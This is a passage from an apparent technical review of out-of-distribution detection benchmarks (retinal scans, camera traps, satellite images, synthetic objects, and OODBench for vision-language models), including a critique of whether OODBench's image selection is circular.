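Retinal photographs offer a larger medical task with a clear use. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) tests whether a network can detect diabetic eye disease and refer its most uncertain cases to an expert. The paper warns against relying on UCI, a collection of small datasets, because success there can steer researchers towards methods that don't suit large applications. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) develops the idea into the RETINA Benchmark, a set of tasks designed with expert guidance. The benchmark's scans include images from the EyePACS dataset, and its positive class is sight-threatening disease.

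A clinic can use this form of selective prediction because the selective risk is the error rate on the scans that no expert checks.

With retinal scans, researchers may also be able to skip pretraining. On diabetic retinopathy, the best ResNet-50s trained from scratch were slightly more accurate than the pretrained Plex models, whereas a standard bird classifier lost much of its accuracy without pretraining. When an application has enough labelled images of its own, researchers can remove pretraining exposure completely with little loss of accuracy, though calibration may be somewhat worse.

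### Camera traps and satellites

Wildlife photographs provide a covariate shift that occurs in practice and doesn't introduce new classes. For the camera-trap half of Wilds-FS-X, Noda and colleagues randomly chose 91 of iWildCam's animal classes as known and used the other 90, plus empty frames, as unknown. The covariate shift comes from cameras in new locations. For the satellite half, they split FMoW's 62 types of building and land use equally into known and unknown classes, and the covariate shift is a change in the year of the image.

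The nine detectors' rankings on ImageNet don't carry over to the camera-trap images, even though all nine use CLIP, whose web training images probably include many of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution animals. Their ranking on the camera-trap images has a rank correlation of −0.43 with their ranking on ImageNet-X and 0.12 with their ranking on the common ImageNet-1K tests.

The classification results give further reason to suspect that the best scores on these images don't come from recognising species. NegLabel had the highest AUROC, but it relies on CLIP without further training, which identified only 8% of the known animals at the original camera locations and 15% at the new ones. LoCoOp, a few-shot method, raised accuracy to 43–45%, but its AUROC was 13 points lower than NegLabel's. Separate scores for empty frames and unknown species would show what NegLabel detects.

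### New photographs and synthetic objects

Photographs taken after a model was trained can't have been in its training data. When that data is secret, this is one of the few guarantees outsiders have, but it doesn't extend to the objects in the photographs, most of which are familiar.

The guarantee also no longer holds once a later web-scale dataset includes the photographs, as may have happened with ImageNet-V2. A benchmark based on dates would therefore need new images for each generation of models, which would make scores from different years hard to compare.

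If the unknown images are recent and the known ones are ten years old, a detector may also respond to newer cameras or changes in editing style. Photographing known and unknown objects at the same time, with the same equipment, would avoid this. The satellite images give a rough indication that a change of year doesn't always matter. CLIP's accuracy without further training was 20.1% on images from the same period as the training set and 22.6% on images from other years, though Noda and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the year on detection.

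Synthetic images can show things that no camera has recorded. Gutbrod and colleagues describe an earlier competition, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, that used brain MRI and abdominal CT scans as ID data and artificially altered scans as part of its OOD data. Detectors' performance varied greatly across types of anomaly, and none was reliable enough for clinical use. Altered scans are easy to make and come with exact labels, but a detector can succeed by finding traces of the editing. A good score on artificial damage also doesn't show that the detector would detect a rare disease.

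Image generators learn from existing photographs, so their output may only rearrange parts of known classes, as many of Mukhoti and colleagues' near-OOD images did. Building new objects in 3D software would give a designer more control over their shape. Their materials and parts might still be familiar, and their rendering style would distinguish them from photographs. Rendering known objects with the same software would control for style. Even then, the test would measure how a network responds to invented shapes, which may not predict how it responds to an unfamiliar animal or machine.

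### OODBench and models with unknown training data

Large vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, have no fixed list of classes, and their training data is often not public. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an object as OOD if it is unrelated to the main subject of the picture or has an unusual form, whether or not the model has seen its class. GPT-4o, for example, failed to find one such object, a book in a photograph of a living room.

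To find such objects automatically, they took labelled images from two collections of everyday scenes (COCO and LVIS) and two of street scenes (nuScenes and Cityscapes). They used CLIP and BLIP-2, another model trained on images and text, to score how well each object's name c matches its image x. A model flags the pair if

$$S(x,c) < T \quad \text{or} \quad S(x,c) < \max_{c' \neq c} S(x,c')$$

where T is 0.05. Pairs that both models flag form the hard set, and pairs that only one flags form the simple set. People then check a sample. Taken literally, the second condition flags at least one object in almost any image with two kinds of labelled object, because only one name can have the highest score.

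The test has a question about whether the image contains the object, followed by the same question in the negative, so random answers score 50%. The table gives accuracy for five of the ten models. Most were released in 2024, so the figures don't describe current systems.

| Model | ID pairs | Simple OOD pairs | Hard OOD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
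| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79% | 64.54% | 63.22% |

This tests recognition rather than OOD detection, because the models have no option to reject an image as unfamiliar. The drop is still useful to know about, since a driving system has to notice a pedestrian at the edge of the picture whether or not the pedestrian counts as out-of-distribution.

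### Is the test circular?

OODBench's selection has the same problem as that of ImageNet-O, which favoured images that fooled a ResNet-50. OODBench favours objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 match poorly, and some of the tested models, including LLaVA-NeXT, use a CLIP image encoder. This can't fully explain the low scores, because models with other encoders also do badly. Lin and colleagues also repeated the selection on COCO with two different scoring models, and the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 points. The objects are therefore hard for many models, but not necessarily OOD.

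Lin and colleagues checked for overlap with the training data of 50 open models that had trained on COCO. They applied their selection rule to COCO's training images and checked whether any text accompanying an image in a model's training data named the flagged object. For 49 models, the overlap was at most 5%, with 95% confidence. They infer that the data would be OOD for at least 89% of comparable models.

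That audit shows that the text seldom mentioned the object in that particular picture, but the models had still trained on the picture and on many others with books in them. The selection rule would also produce a similar result anyway, since CLIP and BLIP-2 learned from captions and tend to give low scores to things that captions leave out. The 89% figure is too precise, because many of the 50 models are different sizes of the same system and probably share training data. Only two of the ten models in the main test, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, belong to families in the audit.

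The argument is most clearly circular for GPT-4o and Gemini, because it uses their drop in accuracy both to establish that the data are OOD and to measure how well they handle OOD data. The training data of these two models are secret, so Lin and colleagues compare their drop with that of the two InternVL models. The drops are similar, and the paper takes this as evidence that the data are OOD for the closed models too. But any difficult set of questions could lower all four scores by similar amounts.

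Lin and colleagues anticipate the objection that the objects are merely hard. They built a second set from COCO using objects that were difficult for an object-detection network. Gemini lost 6 points on that set and 25 on the hard OOD pairs, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 33 and 15. The different pattern of losses shows that the two selection rules find different kinds of difficulty, but not that either kind lies outside the training data.

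A less circular test would start from the training data of an open model. Researchers could choose pairs of images showing objects of the same class, size and position, where the training text names the object in only one image. They could then train copies of the model with and without those mentions. If accuracy on new images fell when the mentions were missing, lack of exposure would be the cause. If it didn't, the low scores on OODBench would more likely be due to objects being small or partly hidden.
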